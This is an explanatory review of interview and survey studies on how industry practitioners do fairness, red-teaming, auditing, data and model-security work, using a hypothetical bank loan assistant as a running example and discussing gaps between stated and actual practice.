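# What interviews with practitioners show about how AI safety work is done

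## Who is studied, and how such studies are made

In research on AI safety work, practitioners are people whose jobs include building, testing, governing or auditing AI systems. Since the late 2010s, social scientists and computer scientists have interviewed, surveyed and occasionally observed them at work to learn how companies look for harm in their AI systems and what happens when someone finds it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) collects 161 peer-reviewed studies of this sort, dating from 2019 to August 2025.

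AI safety work, in the broad sense, is any work meant to find or prevent harm from AI systems, but many machine-learning researchers use the term more narrowly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. It classed research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as "AI safety", and research on discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions as "AI ethics". Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, so they contain little about people at work. Most interview studies use the label "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability of AI systems.

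### Four groups of practitioners

An online bank might want a chat assistant that answers questions about loans and tells customers whether they are likely to qualify. Machine-learning engineers would build it by adapting a language model bought from another company and training a second model on past applications to predict who will repay. They would test both models for accuracy.

A fairness or responsible AI specialist then checks the predictions group by group. The specialist may use a fairness toolkit, software that measures or reduces differences in how a model treats groups of people. If the model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, the specialist asks the engineers to change the data or the model, and writes down what the system is for and where it fails. Companies have made this job more formal since about 2023, according to Deng and colleagues.

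Red teamers deliberately try to make an AI system fail or produce harm, so that someone can fix the fault before customers encounter it. At the bank, a red teamer might try to get the assistant to reveal another customer's details or recommend a ruinous loan. Red teaming began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and business before AI companies adopted it (Ren, Cheon and Li, *Organization Matters*, 2025).

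Auditors come last. An algorithm audit is a structured check of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against some standard or concern. The auditor may be a bank employee, a contractor or an uninvited outsider. For the loan assistant, the audit would include reading the specialist's test results, repeating some of the tests and checking the results against lending law. A manager then decides whether to launch the assistant.

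Of the 17 people whom Ren and colleagues interviewed about red teaming, three were engineers who also worked as red teamers, and one was a product manager with red teaming among other duties. Studies of "red teamers" or "ethics workers" therefore cover people who do a certain task, and their job titles vary a good deal.

### Stated and actual practice

Stated practice is what an organisation says it does, as in a bank's written procedures, and actual practice is what its staff do day to day. Researchers in two older fields had names for the gap between them well before anyone interviewed AI red teamers.

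One field is safety science, where *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes "work as imagined" from "work as done". The first is the set of assumptions, spoken or unspoken, that people hold about how work should go, and the second is how it does go, in one case or routinely. Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He explains that the two differ because every plan assumes certain conditions, and conditions change. People who plan their own day notice a mismatch at once and adjust, but people who plan for others usually sit somewhere else, with old and incomplete information, and have little chance to learn that the plan has failed. An example would be a head-office rule that every fairness review takes five days.

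Hollnagel treats the gap between the plan and what workers actually do as a source of information about the work. He argues that managers should find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits. He rejects the view of older schools of management that the plan is right and the worker is falling short, but he also rejects rewriting the plan to match whatever staff happen to do.

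Organisation theorists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the outcome it intended. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) cites Meyer and Rowan (1977) for the early version of the idea, that organisations adopt policies that satisfy outsiders and shield their daily routines from inspection. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of a school whose principal introduces a formal scheme to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

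*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argues that scholars of policy–practice decoupling had overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which staff carry out a policy faithfully but it does not produce the intended result. Jabbouri and colleagues suggest that as outsiders monitor organisations more closely, the organisations put real effort into policies they first adopted for show, but may still miss the goal. One of their examples is the British police, who introduced part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

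At the bank, policy–practice decoupling would mean that nobody performs the compulsory fairness review. Means–ends decoupling would mean that the specialist performs it every time but uses a measure that misses how the loans hurt people. This second kind is harder to catch, because an auditor who checked only whether reviews took place would pass the bank. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for means–ends decoupling, since outcomes are hard to measure and the people pressing for change inside the company are often championing an outside cause. Ren and colleagues apply the same reasoning to red teaming, where a team can spend its effort on following the process without reducing the serious risks. Bromley and Powell add that means–ends decoupling makes an organisation's internal structure more complex, keeps it constantly reforming, and diverts resources from its core goals.

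In symbolic compliance, a related concept, an organisation adopts the documents, roles or reviews that a rule asks for without changing its decisions or risks. Deng and colleagues take the idea from legal scholarship on American employers, who built up personnel procedures in response to anti-discrimination law. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of due diligence even where employers' practices had stayed the same.

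The questions a researcher asks about a transcript depend on which of these traditions they work in. Suppose an engineer at the bank says that the team fills in its fairness checklist after launch. Someone trained on Hollnagel would ask what in the schedule made that sensible. An organisation theorist would ask whom the bank hoped to satisfy with a checklist. The engineer may well not know, and an interview with the engineer alone will rarely settle either question.

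### How researchers make an interview study

Most of these studies use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a prepared list of questions but can pursue whatever comes up. Ali and colleagues' study of ethics staff and Ren and colleagues' study of red teamers show the usual steps.

Recruiting practitioners is slow. Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, and listed 85 people who differed in position, background and type of company. They found more by asking interviewees for referrals (snowball sampling) and by following LinkedIn's suggestions. They wrote to more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or on the advice of company lawyers, so the sample leans towards people who felt free to talk. Ren and colleagues recruited in China through LinkedIn, X,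 WeChat, Discord and referrals. Five of their 17 participants were university researchers. The researchers turned away two volunteers who tested AI for textile factories, because the faults they looked for damaged cloth rather than harming users.

Ren and colleagues tested their question list on the first two participants, then reworded and reordered it. The remaining 15 interviews lasted 26 to 102 minutes, with an average of 46. They began with easy topics, such as a typical day at work, then moved on to attack strategies and tools, and left stress and mental health until late. How researchers introduce a study also affects the answers they get. Ali and colleagues told participants that they were interested in barriers and challenges to AI ethics work, which encourages them to talk about barriers. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer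 look good, has the opposite effect. The transcripts alone don't show how far the two cancel out.

Universities require ethics approval and the participant's consent to record an interview, and some people agree to talk but not to be recorded. Four of the 25 people in the study by Ali and colleagues refused recording because they saw a risk to their jobs, so the interviewer took detailed notes instead.

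Researchers usually analyse the transcripts using thematic analysis, in which they label passages with codes and group the codes into recurring themes. In the red teaming study, two coders began by reading five to ten transcripts independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. When one participant described furious managers ordering the team to stop its attacks, the researchers filed the passage under organisational factors. They ended with 266 codes, which they sorted into 31 categories and then into a few broad themes.

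A second coder guards against one person's idiosyncratic readings, but coding still involves a good deal of judgement. Ali and colleagues first built their analysis from what people had told them, then reread the material with the theory of decoupling in mind. Their finding that ethics policy and practice did not match is therefore an interpretation, and readers can check how well the quoted passages support it.

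Those passages appear under a false name or a number. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of responsible AI, gave participants letter codes and also described employers, job titles, technologies and places only in general terms, because the field is small enough for colleagues to recognise one another. This protects people who could lose their jobs, but it also means that readers often cannot tell whether three complaints about skipped reviews come from three companies or from one.

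An interview study of 25 people chosen for their variety can show what sorts of problems arise and how they come about, but not how common they are. A statement such as "most participants said" describes only the sample. It is therefore useful to check findings against evidence gathered in a different way, which is called triangulation. That evidence can come from surveys, company documents or ethnography, in which the researcher spends extended time among the people studied and watches what they do.

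### The size and shape of the literature

Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew and searched four computer-science databases by keyword. To find papers from other disciplines, they also searched databases such as Web of Science and PubMed, reading only the first 300 results for each query, and then searched the journals where they had found relevant papers. Finally, they followed citations backwards and forwards until they found nothing new. To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, study practitioners by an empirical method such as interviews or surveys, and concern AI in industry. These rules excluded work solely on public-sector developers and anything that companies or journalists had published without peer review.

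The number of papers rose from two in 2019 to 11 in 2020, 21 in 2022, 37 in 2023 and 49 in 2024. The first eight months of 2025 added 21, a slower pace than the year before, though some of the field's conferences are held in the autumn, after the cut-off.

| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Contextual inquiry | 3 | not given |
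| Controlled experiments | 2 | not given |

Some papers combine methods; 18 of the workshop papers also used interviews. A few large surveys, with as many as 1,000 respondents, raise the survey average. Three of the 161 papers use contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work and questions them as they go. The field's knowledge of actual practice therefore comes mostly from what practitioners have said about it. The 106 papers that used interviews had an average of 27 interviewees each, or nearly 2,900 in total, counting twice anyone who took part in two studies.

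The participants are an uneven sample of the industry. The two largest groups come from the United States and Britain (the review gives conflicting figures for the American share), and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers who research users' needs appear often. Lawyers, executives, compliance officers and procurement staff appear much less often, although they also decide what a company builds or buys.

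Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI and the tools for checking it. All nine had published studies that met the review's own criteria, so they know the material well but are also assessing a field they helped to make. These ties are unlikely to bias the counts of papers and methods, but they could more easily bias judgements about how much companies have improved.

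Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are the least studied. Most of the 161 studies deal with predictive or other traditional machine learning, such as the bank's repayment model, and relatively few with systems that generate text or images. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that researchers have yet to study properly, and say it is unclear whether findings about documentation, expertise and accountability apply to them.

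## Interviews with fairness and responsible AI staff

Seven studies published between 2019 and 2025 describe how practitioners try to make AI products fair and what gets in their way. The studies involved about 200 people in total, at companies that the researchers mostly leave unnamed. None was designed to study frontier AI companies. The first four came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they describe the work before generative AI became widespread.

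### What the researchers asked, and what they heard

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies. They knew of only one earlier study that had asked practitioners about fairness, and it dealt with the public sector. They first spoke briefly with six product managers, then interviewed 29 engineers, data scientists, designers and others for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewer went through the stages of building a product and asked about times when the team had found something unfair. The interviewer also asked what people would want to know if they could go back with a magical oracle that would answer any question. The researchers hoped this would lead people to describe all their difficulties, including those they thought nobody could solve.

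Academic work on fairness at the time mostly took the training data as given and tried to correct the model, but most interviewees said their teams looked to the data first. One team found that its image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced this to an imbalance in the training images. Adding images was not always easy. Customers complained that a captioning product recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified those from others, and a developer admitted not knowing what the missing Taiwanese celebrities looked like. Teams often learned of serious faults only from complaints or the press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

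The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how widespread these experiences were. Respondents saw different questions depending on their earlier answers, so many questions went to only some of them. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages Holstein and colleagues report.

| Answer | Share | Number who saw the question |
|---|---|---|
| Team gives fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority | 21% | not given |
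| Team gives fairness no priority at all | 36% | not given |
| Team has found possible fairness problems in its products | 49% | about 168 |
| Team has found none, but the respondent suspects there may be some | 80% | about 86 |
| Team has fairness metrics or targets | 23% | about 69 |
| Team runs automated fairness tests | 20% | about 69 |

The figure for fairness metrics therefore amounts to about 16 people. Holstein and colleagues also recruited partly from teams whose products the press had criticised for bias, and they warned that their interviewees might be unusually motivated. The obstacles they heard about slowed down people who were already trying to address unfairness, and a team that had never looked for it would not have run into most of them.

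Rakova, Yang and colleagues studied the organisations around product teams in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). In late 2019 they interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who did responsible AI work as part of their jobs or in their spare time. Of the 26, 21 were based in the United States. The researchers asked how the work had begun, who was accountable for it, how performance reviews treated it and what the interviewees would like to see instead. Interviewees most commonly described employers that acted only under pressure from the press or regulators. A few described reviews that took place before anything had gone wrong. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

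By 2020, several companies and public bodies had turned their AI principles into checklists, mostly without involving the people who would have to fill them in. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, first in interviews and then in workshops where participants marked which items would be easy or hard for their team. The draft covered six stages, from the first idea for a system to its upkeep after launch. The researchers had in mind the example of aviation, where pilots had missed vital actions because they skipped or combined checks that seemed redundant. Participants said that fairness work depended on enthusiastic individuals. They thought a checklist might give those people more influence, provided that it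 fitted the team's existing routine and the company's culture supported it.

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021), a study of how teams plan disaggregated evaluations. These evaluations measure a system's performance separately for each group of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some groups. The researchers interviewed product managers, then asked their teams to plan such an evaluation for their own product over two 90-minute workshops. Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams at three companies took part. They had trouble deciding what to measure, which groups to compare and where to get the data. The researchers were present while the teams worked on their plans, so they did not have to rely only on what people remembered.

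In 25 interviews, Ali and colleagues spoke mostly with specialists whose whole job was ethics or responsible AI. These specialists generally found product teams friendly, but they had no authority to require anything, so they had to win colleagues over one at a time. Dave (a pseudonym), who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had influence on a team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs", and they found that raising the same concern could work with one team and fail with another.

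The job also carried personal risk. Dave left an earlier employer because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a product and would have no protection if he did. Many interviewees said this pressure was greatest for colleagues from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work.

Persuading colleagues is harder when they mean different things by "fairness". *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and five workshops with 23 practitioners in seven roles at 17 companies. Technical staff tended to judge fairness from a model's outputs, while designers and product managers thought about what users would experience. When a designer scheduled a second fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the first one hadn't already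 given them the answer. Some practitioners worked to explain fairness to colleagues. One data scientist worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through healthcare scenarios. A machine-learning engineer wrote an introductory course in their spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees. Managers seldom noticed such work, and most organisations left it out of annual evaluations.

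*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, December 2025) reports 26 interviews covering 23 countries. It treats fairness as a software requirement, a condition that a program must satisfy. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, then named other aspects of fairness as they talked. Their teams cleaned and rebalanced data but wrote down fairness requirements inconsistently, and often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features. Most of the earlier interviewees whose location is known worked in the United States, so this wider spread makes it less likely that the complaint is limited to American companies.

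### How a commitment weakens on its way to a product

Suppose the bank with the loan assistant promises that its AI will treat every customer fairly. The studies point to seven places where that promise can weaken. No researcher followed one promise through one company, so the sequence here combines accounts from different employers, and a real product might run into only some of these problems.

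In the checklist study, Madaio and colleagues observed that abstract principles are hard to act on and can conceal disagreement about what they mean. Boufaied and colleagues quote a requirement that a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer can't test this requirement as worded, because "fairly" might mean different things. It might mean demographic parity, in which the model approves the same share of each group. Or it might mean equalised odds, in which the model approves the same share of the people who would repay in every group, and the same share of those who would not.

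These definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 80 in the first and 50 in the second would repay. A model that approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not satisfies equalised odds. It approves 72 + 4 = 76 people in the first group and 45 + 10 = 55 in the second, so it fails demographic parity. Approved applicants also default at different rates, 4 of 76 (about 5%) in the first group and 10 of 55 (about 18%) in the second. A model that has equal error rates and approves some defaulters will show such a gap whenever the groups repay at different rates. Boufaied and colleagues describe the same conflict in COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Somebody at the bank has to choose a definition without guidance from the published promise.

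Often nobody is responsible for making decisions about fairness. One person told Rakova and colleagues that raising algorithmic fairness at work led to the question "Whose job is this?" Of the 26 people they interviewed, 14 worked only on responsible AI and 11 worked on it outside their official role. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model planned for release. Some volunteers struggled to explain this work in their performance reviews.

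Even a determined volunteer needs some of the engineers' time. Sam, formerly at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams said they had to get to launch. Practitioners in the checklist study also feared that raising fairness concerns would hurt them socially and reduce their chances of promotion, according to the later paper by Madaio and colleagues. That paper also has a little evidence about behaviour. Between the two workshops, the researchers encouraged teams, whose members had volunteered for a study of fairness, to continue planning their evaluation. None of the seven teams that came back two to six weeks later had discussed it, although some had other fairness work under way.

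To compare groups, a team must also know who belongs to which. Developers of educational software told Holstein and colleagues that school and district policies and federal privacy law typically prevent companies from collecting this information about American schoolchildren. Some teams tried using figures for a whole region or organisation but soon gave up for lack of time. One interviewee pointed out that a school's overall make-up is a poor guide to who uses a product if only the gifted pupils use it. A team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use. Lenders face restrictions on demographic data too, so the bank might well be unable to compare groups either.

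The team must also choose a performance metric. The 2023 collaboration study by Deng and colleagues highlights the finding, from the disaggregated-evaluation workshops, that people defaulted to their existing metrics, which may be poorly suited to finding differences between groups. At the bank, the existing metric might be overall accuracy, which can be equal for men and women even if the model wrongly refuses more women and wrongly approves more men.

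Numbers can help persuade engineers. One product manager in the collaboration study scored models from 1 to 10, partly on whether anyone had analysed their fairness, because engineers dislike low scores. Another found that figures from a fairness toolkit helped in talking to data scientists but left out much of what mattered about the harm. In the study by Ali and colleagues, engineers responded to toolkits by asking whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A team that picks a pass mark anyway risks means–ends decoupling, where it meets the target without making the product fairer.

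Teams often came to the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any large change would threaten the launch date. Gabriel, a specialist with a background in philosophy, thought that earlier contact would remove most of the resentment, and wondered why teams came so late. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics and product development follow separate logics inside a company. A simpler explanation is that no rule required teams to come sooner. Several interviewees recalled cases where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, which is much easier to accept before anyone has built it.

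Finally, the company may reorganise. James, a doctoral student, had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what his predecessors had already tried. Reorganisations are meant to help a company respond quickly to new priorities, but they especially hurt people like Dave, whose influence depends on knowing the right person on each team.

Managers who turn down such recommendations hardly appear in these studies. One exception is Siva, a director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed for contrast. He had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said a small group could not audit every product, and each team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said problems rarely surfaced, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His point about the fairness team's size is still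 reasonable. Without more interviews like this one, it is hard to tell how often managers reject recommendations because they want to protect a launch date, and how often because the evidence is weak.

### How many papers report the problem

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of 161 papers, about three-quarters, mention companies giving responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The count gives a survey of 1,000 people the same weight as a workshop with 12, and it includes both papers that measured the problem and papers in which a few interviewees complained about it. It therefore does not show what share of companies neglect the work, or what share of practitioners believe it is neglected. In some of the remaining papers, the researchers may not have asked about the problem.

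The papers are also less independent than the total suggests. Four of the seven studies described here have overlapping authors: Holstein's, the two led by Madaio, and the one on collaboration. Researchers in this field often recruit through their own contacts, so some people may have spoken to more than one team. Many interviewers also ask about barriers, and lack of support from management is an easy one to name. The reviewers give the same figure, more than 120 papers, for the complaint that practitioners lack expertise, so the counts don't show which of the two problems a company should tackle first.

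The complaint has persisted, appearing in papers from both 2019 and 2025. Both interviews and surveys have recorded it, and research groups with no members in common, such as Ali's and Boufaied's, have reported it. One badly run employer or one interviewer's leading questions could not explain this pattern.

### What later studies found

Some of the difficulties have eased since the early interviews. Before about 2022, many participants in the reviewed studies had never tested a model for fairness, or had done so only after a public incident. Since 2023 many have described established procedures, and some fairness specialists have built dedicated testing pipelines. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues also finds more committees with responsibility for the work. (Repeat surveys and interviews offer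 a better test of change than comparing different groups of people.)

In 2020, few teams had used a fairness checklist day to day. When Madaio, Chen and colleagues returned to the subject in 2024, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, they watched data scientists and product managers rewrite checklist items to suit their own product and tools.

Fairness work is still short of time and staff. Participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said that deadlines left room for only a superficial check for bias, and that companies assigned software engineers to building models first. The shortages were worse at start-ups than at large companies, because start-ups were trying to survive and seldom had a responsible AI team. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation based on nine practitioners, Malone-Gawu (2025) describes good intentions that weakened over time under ambiguous policies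 and fast development. Nine people are weak evidence on their own, but Boufaied and colleagues heard much the same from 26 others. More companies now seem to have someone whose job is to ask about fairness, but that person may not be able to delay a launch.

### What staff say has helped

Some practitioners have succeeded by adding fairness work to a process their company already requires. A data scientist in the 2023 collaboration study by Deng and colleagues had repeatedly proposed a fairness checklist, and the company had refused each time. A teammate then suggested adding a few fairness questions to the privacy assessment that every team had to complete before launch. Because the assessment was mandatory, nobody had to be persuaded to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking how they could work on fairness. But the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last and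 wanted managers to provide separate resources.

Staff can also use the law to persuade managers. In many of the reviewed studies, practitioners described their work to managers as preparation for regulation, and they found that rules could help even before they took effect. This argument works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. But a legal duty may lead companies to do only the formal part of the work. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues found that employers in finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, often listed fairness testing as a requirement without providing people who knew how to do it.

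Customers can also influence what a company supports. At some companies, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once buyers asked for it. But the people at risk are not always the customers. In the evaluation workshops, Madaio and colleagues found that business pressures led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. If the bank buys a language model, the supplier's customer is the bank. An applicant misled by the assistant has no contract with the supplier and may not know the supplier exists.

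Staff also appeal to the company's own interests. Kate, an interviewee in the study by Ali and colleagues, seldom said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Some interviewees in the study by Rakova and colleagues pointed out that repairs cost less before launch, or asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. Staff can't always prove that acting is in the company's interest. James's team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence.

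Many practitioners and researchers object that business arguments for fairness work produce superficial compliance. A manager who funds the work to protect the company's reputation may be satisfied with a press release or a toolkit, and has little reason to fund anything that costs more than it returns. The 2026 review cites cases of companies adopting fairness tools mainly for public relations, or following ethical practices only when it suited their commercial incentives. Some management scholars argue instead that responsible AI will get lasting support only if its long-term financial value becomes part of company strategy. Both sides rely mostly on accounts of what persuaded managers, but persuading a manager to increase the budget does not by itself make a product fairer.

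Practitioners have also asked for power that does not depend on persuasion. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference and asked 13 small groups what would help a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system, and wanted the veto to stand whatever the commercial cost. Participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so the proposal shows what advocates want but not whether a company would agree to it.

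## Interviews with machine-learning engineers on data, security and testing

For most machine-learning engineers, preventing harm is one of many duties. The engineers who build a bank's loan model, for example, also choose its training data, protect it against attackers and decide what to test, usually while trying to improve its accuracy before a deadline. Six interview studies published between 2020 and 2026 cover these duties, but none focuses on frontier AI companies.

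### How neglected data leads to harm

In mid-2020, researchers at Google interviewed 53 people building AI for purposes such as diagnosing disease, assessing credit and detecting landslides. They reported the results in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-three of the interviewees worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda or Ghana.

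The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes trouble later and leaves the team with a growing amount of repair work. By their count, 49 of the 53 interviewees had experienced at least one, and 24 had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers deliberately chose fields where mistakes are serious and good data is often scarce, so these figures don't show how common data cascades are across the whole industry.

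One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, so that wildlife patrols could go there first. The cascade began with the records of past attacks, which left out most attacks without the developers knowing. A model trained on such records learns where people have recorded poaching, which may not be where most of it happens. Ordinary testing would probably not have caught this, because developers usually check a model's predictions against records they held back from training, and those records have the same gaps.

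After the team deployed the model, patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The developers found the cause only after working with the patrollers. By then, the predictions could have drawn scarce patrols into the wrong areas and left poachers free to hunt elsewhere. Sambasivan and colleagues describe increased poaching as a risk, without evidence that it occurred.

Financial records can have similar faults. A bank sees whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records reveal little about whether the people it turned away would have repaid. One interviewee in India, who worked on credit assessment, estimated that 10–15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were inaccurate, and said there was no way to correct them. A model trained on those decisions also learns the mistakes.

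Lack of expertise in the subject, as in the poaching case, contributed to cascades for 23 interviewees. Twenty-nine had trouble because the physical world changed or was messier than their training data. Some teams trained eye-disease models on clean images, and the models failed when specks of dust appeared on the pictures. Such faults could take two or three years to show up. Eleven interviewees described missing documentation. One medical robotics project lost four months of data after collaborators changed how they recorded it.

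Seventeen interviewees described conflicting rewards. New models bring publications, which help people get jobs, whereas improvements to data are hard to track. People who collect data may gain nothing from doing it well. The founder of an Indian health start-up recalled a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month however carefully they recorded data, and who eventually lost motivation. In a few projects, field workers made data up. High payments did not always help, because they sometimes led to over-sampling, which skewed the data. Eight of the 14 interviewees in Africa described conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. American teams mostly used existing sources such as satellite images, so they depended less on nurses, farmers or patrollers to collect data.

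Many interviewees had also never learned to collect or clean data, because their university courses used tidy practice datasets. Some precautions take little effort, such as keeping detailed field notes. An American aquaculture team's notes included the time of a lunch break, which later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of a rare dataset.

### Why companies did little to defend their models

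In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model's training data to change its behaviour. Attackers can also alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, or send a model many queries in order to copy it or recover private data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks, which have also happened outside the laboratory. Mink, Kaur and colleagues point out in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023) that criminals have fooled the facial recognition system of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate victims.

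*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews by Microsoft researchers with the lead developer and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations, though in some smaller ones the same person did both jobs. All 28 considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Twenty-two did not secure their models, three did, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. (The paper's introduction puts the number of organisations without the right tools higher, at 25.) Most of the 28 worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, where security matters more than usual, so the average company had probably done even less.

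When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning. The researchers suggest these organisations remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had manipulated into posting abuse. But one security analyst saw phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure because large companies had released it. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust.

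Mink and colleagues wanted to know why defences were missing. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The interviewers did not mention security while asking about people's backgrounds and projects, to see who would bring it up unprompted.

Almost none of the 21 participants had tested a model against attack before releasing it, and none monitored a model in use for attacks. They learned what their projects, courses and compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on models. The available material was mostly research papers, which they found hard to use. It was unclear who in their companies was responsible for defending models, and machine-learning teams had little contact with security teams. Several participants considered machine learning and security completely separate fields. *Comparative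 Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 72 practitioners, by Boenisch and colleagues, also found low awareness and a tendency to put functionality first.

Doing little to defend a model against attacks may sometimes be sensible. Mink and colleagues explain that many early defences failed against attackers who knew how they worked, and that defences with mathematical guarantees often make a model less accurate and more complex. A company that faces phishing every day could reasonably deal with that first. But the interviewees could not judge whether doing little was sensible in their case, because they neither tested their models nor watched for attacks.

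The findings are also several years old. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues described AI red teaming as unexplored outside Facebook, but it has since become a distinct job.

### Building on other people's models

Many developers now start from a pre-trained model, which another organisation has already trained on a large general dataset. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) combines interviews, a survey and a collection of reported incidents to study how these developers deal with failures.

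The researchers wrote to 667 users of Hugging Face, a public library of models, and 13 took part. Another five came from the researchers' own contacts. Two of the 18 interviews produced nothing useful, leaving 16. The researchers then surveyed 86 people who worked in information technology and had built software with AI. Finally, they sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms with links to news coverage.

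When the interviewers asked about "AI safety", participants talked about false statements, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable software. When someone moved on to superintelligence or carbon emissions, the interviewer steered the conversation back, so the study can't show how much these developers care about such risks.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (out of 5) | Share of the 874 incidents |
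|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Content of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and transfer of data and models | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Unreliable models | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |

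One incident can count towards several rows. Survey respondents considered nearly everything very important, so the averages are close together and their order means little. Gao and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that developers pay too little attention to misuse. They may be right, but the incidents often involve different products from those the developers were building. About 43% of the incidents concern computer vision, including self-driving cars, compared with 15% of the respondents' projects. The low share of data problems among the incidents also doesn't show that developers worry too much about data, because a journalist who reports a biased result can rarely see the dataset that caused it.

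The gap between developers' concerns and their reported practices was widest at the start of a project. In the survey, 96% rated checking the content of pre-training data as very or extremely important. Yet only three of the 16 interviewees described looking into what a dataset contained, and five described studying information about the model's risks. One developer said of choosing a model from Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". The survey can't confirm this gap because it asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded these early checks. Some interviewees may also have made such checks without mentioning them.

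Testing was more common, and 14 of the 16 interviewees did some. It ranged from trying a few random questions to combining automated measures with human review. One developer of a speech recognition product for children in rural areas worked with local organisations to record a wider range of accents, then trained the model on the recordings. Practices depended heavily on the employer. A developer at a large company had to encrypt datasets before transferring them, whereas one in a small team relied on a verbal agreement.

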